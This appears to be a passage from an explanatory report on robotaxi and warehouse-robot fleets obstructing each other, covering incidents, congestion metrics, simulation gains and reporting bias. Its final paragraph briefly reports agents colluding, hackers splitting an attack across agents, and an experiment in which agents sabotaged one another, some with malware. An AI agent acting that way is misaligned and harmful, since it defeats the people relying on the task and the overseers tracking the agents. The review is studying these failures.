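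A stopped car causes more harm when nobody at the scene can move it. On a highway ramp in Miami, a Waymo stopped diagonally across the lane with a passenger inside for 45 minutes. The passenger described other cars swerving to avoid it, a new danger similar to the secondary conflicts in air traffic. Miami New Times reports that neither the highway patrol nor a Waymo technician would move the car, and a tow truck eventually took it away. Waymo told the paper that it had trained more than 1,400 first responders in Miami and Miami Beach.

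Several robotaxis can stop in one place without obstructing each other, even if they appear to be in a standoff. Fortune (2023) covered a social media post about six cars from another company, Cruise, that stopped at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. Cruise said that its cars sometimes enter a "fail state" and pause. A shared fault could have stopped each of the six regardless of the others. Under the absence baseline, the other five cars did not obstruct the sixth if it would have stopped even with them elsewhere.

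This is also unclear in other cases:

- In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, two Waymos held up a driver at an intersection for 50 minutes.
- Around a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, crowds and road closures.
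- In March 2026, Waymos repeatedly got stuck while turning right at an intersection in Culver City, California. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* could not establish the cause and had no reply from the company.

Regulators' records don't fill the gap, because recalls have mostly concerned cars that broke traffic rules or entered dangerous places. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections that police were directing by hand. California had banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways earlier that month. BGR lists earlier recalls over flooded roads and stopped school buses. None of these was about robotaxis blocking each other.

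### Warehouse fleets

Warehouse operators can track every robot, so they could measure obstruction much more accurately, but most of the figures they publish come from simulations. In Amazon Science's *How Amazon robots navigate congestion*, the Amazon scientist Michael Wolf describes the same pattern as the models of growing robot teams, but doesn't say where the peak lies. A typical Amazon fulfilment centre has at least 4,000 robots. Amazon's researchers first thought that one would need more than 8,000, but there wasn't room for that many.

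*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, defines a measure of the delay that robots cause each other:

congestion delay = (actual travel time − free-flow travel time) / actual travel time.

Free-flow time is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If a set of trips takes 100 minutes but would take 80 under free flow, the congestion delay is 20% of the actual time. Because the baseline removes all interference at once, the measure includes delays that no real fleet could avoid, and it doesn't show which robot caused a delay.

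Amazon Robotics trained four models to imitate recorded movements from its warehouses, without using reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven floors left out of the training data. The best model predicted congestion delay with a relative error of 3.4%, so for a true delay of 20% it would typically predict about 19.3% or 20.7%. The published results don't include how much time the robots actually lost.

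Amazon has also announced that DeepFleet will improve its robots' travel time by 10%. The paper measures how well the models predict movements, but doesn't test how much faster robots travel when a model directs them.

The other published gains come from simulations. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a model that predicts delays over the next minute so that robots can plan routes around them. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for reaching shelves buried behind other shelves. Robots can carry the blocking shelves to another storage area, which adds traffic to the lanes, or shuffle them locally, which takes longer but keeps the lanes clear. The method slowly raises and lowers the penalty for sending shelves away and shifts it in the direction that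 improves throughput.

MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a system developed by researchers at MIT and the warehouse-robot company Symbotic. The system uses reinforcement learning to decide which robots go first, then a conventional planner works out their moves.

| Change | Reported improvement | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Routing around predicted congestion | 4.4% more throughput | Simulation with recorded robot trajectories |
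| Adjusting how robots reach buried shelves | 5.0% more throughput on average across maps and fleet sizes | Simulation |
| The same, when half the stations close partway through | 8.4% more throughput | Simulation |
| Learning which robots go first | About 25% more throughput | Simulation |
| Coordinating robots with DeepFleet | 10% better travel time | Company announcement |

These figures are not comparable, because each study started from a different method. The MIT researchers, whose work Symbotic funded, designed their own simulated warehouses and say their system is still far from real deployment. They used reinforcement learning to train one network that sets priorities for the whole fleet, rather than training separate robots to give way.

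Tokekar and colleagues also show why the cause of congestion is hard to trace. In their simulations, a change in how robots handled buried shelves took about four minutes to affect throughput. In a warehouse with hundreds of robots, the robots in a jam may not be the ones whose earlier actions caused it.

Collisions between warehouse robots can cause much more serious harm than delays. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes a fire at the online grocer's warehouse in south-east London to a collision between three robots. Around 800 staff left the building, and about 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Nobody was hurt, the damage affected less than 1% of the storage grid, and the site was operating again two days later. The collision does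 not prove that the robots failed to coordinate, since a mechanical fault can also cause a collision.

### Reporting bias and missing denominators

Journalists are more likely to report obstruction that happens in public and is easy to film. The San Francisco standoff became known through a viral video. The public doesn't see two warehouse robots delay each other by 12 steps, even if it happens a hundred times a day. News reports therefore probably overrepresent incidents that affect outsiders, and they largely omit small, frequent losses within a fleet.

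News reports can repeat early details that are wrong. A day after Ocado attributed the fire to three robots, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) repeated earlier reports of two robots and added that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear. Several outlets also repeated the same Atlanta neighbour's count, so the number of articles does not reliably indicate the number of incidents or independent witnesses.

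Incident databases can repeat these problems. The OECD's machine-written entry *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (2026) attributes the events to a malfunction in the cars' routing. Waymo had not given a technical explanation, so the entry presents a likely cause as established.

Even a complete list of standoffs would not give a rate. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes problems increasing as Waymo expands to 15 US cities. Some increase would be likely even if the cars were performing no worse. If a fleet in one city grows from 100 to 200 cars, the number of cars that can stall doubles, but the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 to 19,900, so standoffs between cars could roughly quadruple. If the extra 100 cars went to a second city instead, the number of pairs would only double.

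SlashGear notes that Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Distance is a reasonable denominator for crashes. A better denominator for standoffs would be the number of times two robotaxis meet where only one can pass, but only Waymo could count these encounters.

Safety reviews can also miss accidental obstruction. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, concentrates on three incidents. In two, agents coordinated when they should have worked independently, and in the third, hackers divided an attack among several agents. None involved teammates getting in each other's way. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only way groups of agents can fail, and mentions an Anthropic experiment in which agents had to convert the same code into different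 programming languages. The obstruction in that experiment was deliberate, since the agents tried to stop one another, sometimes with malware.
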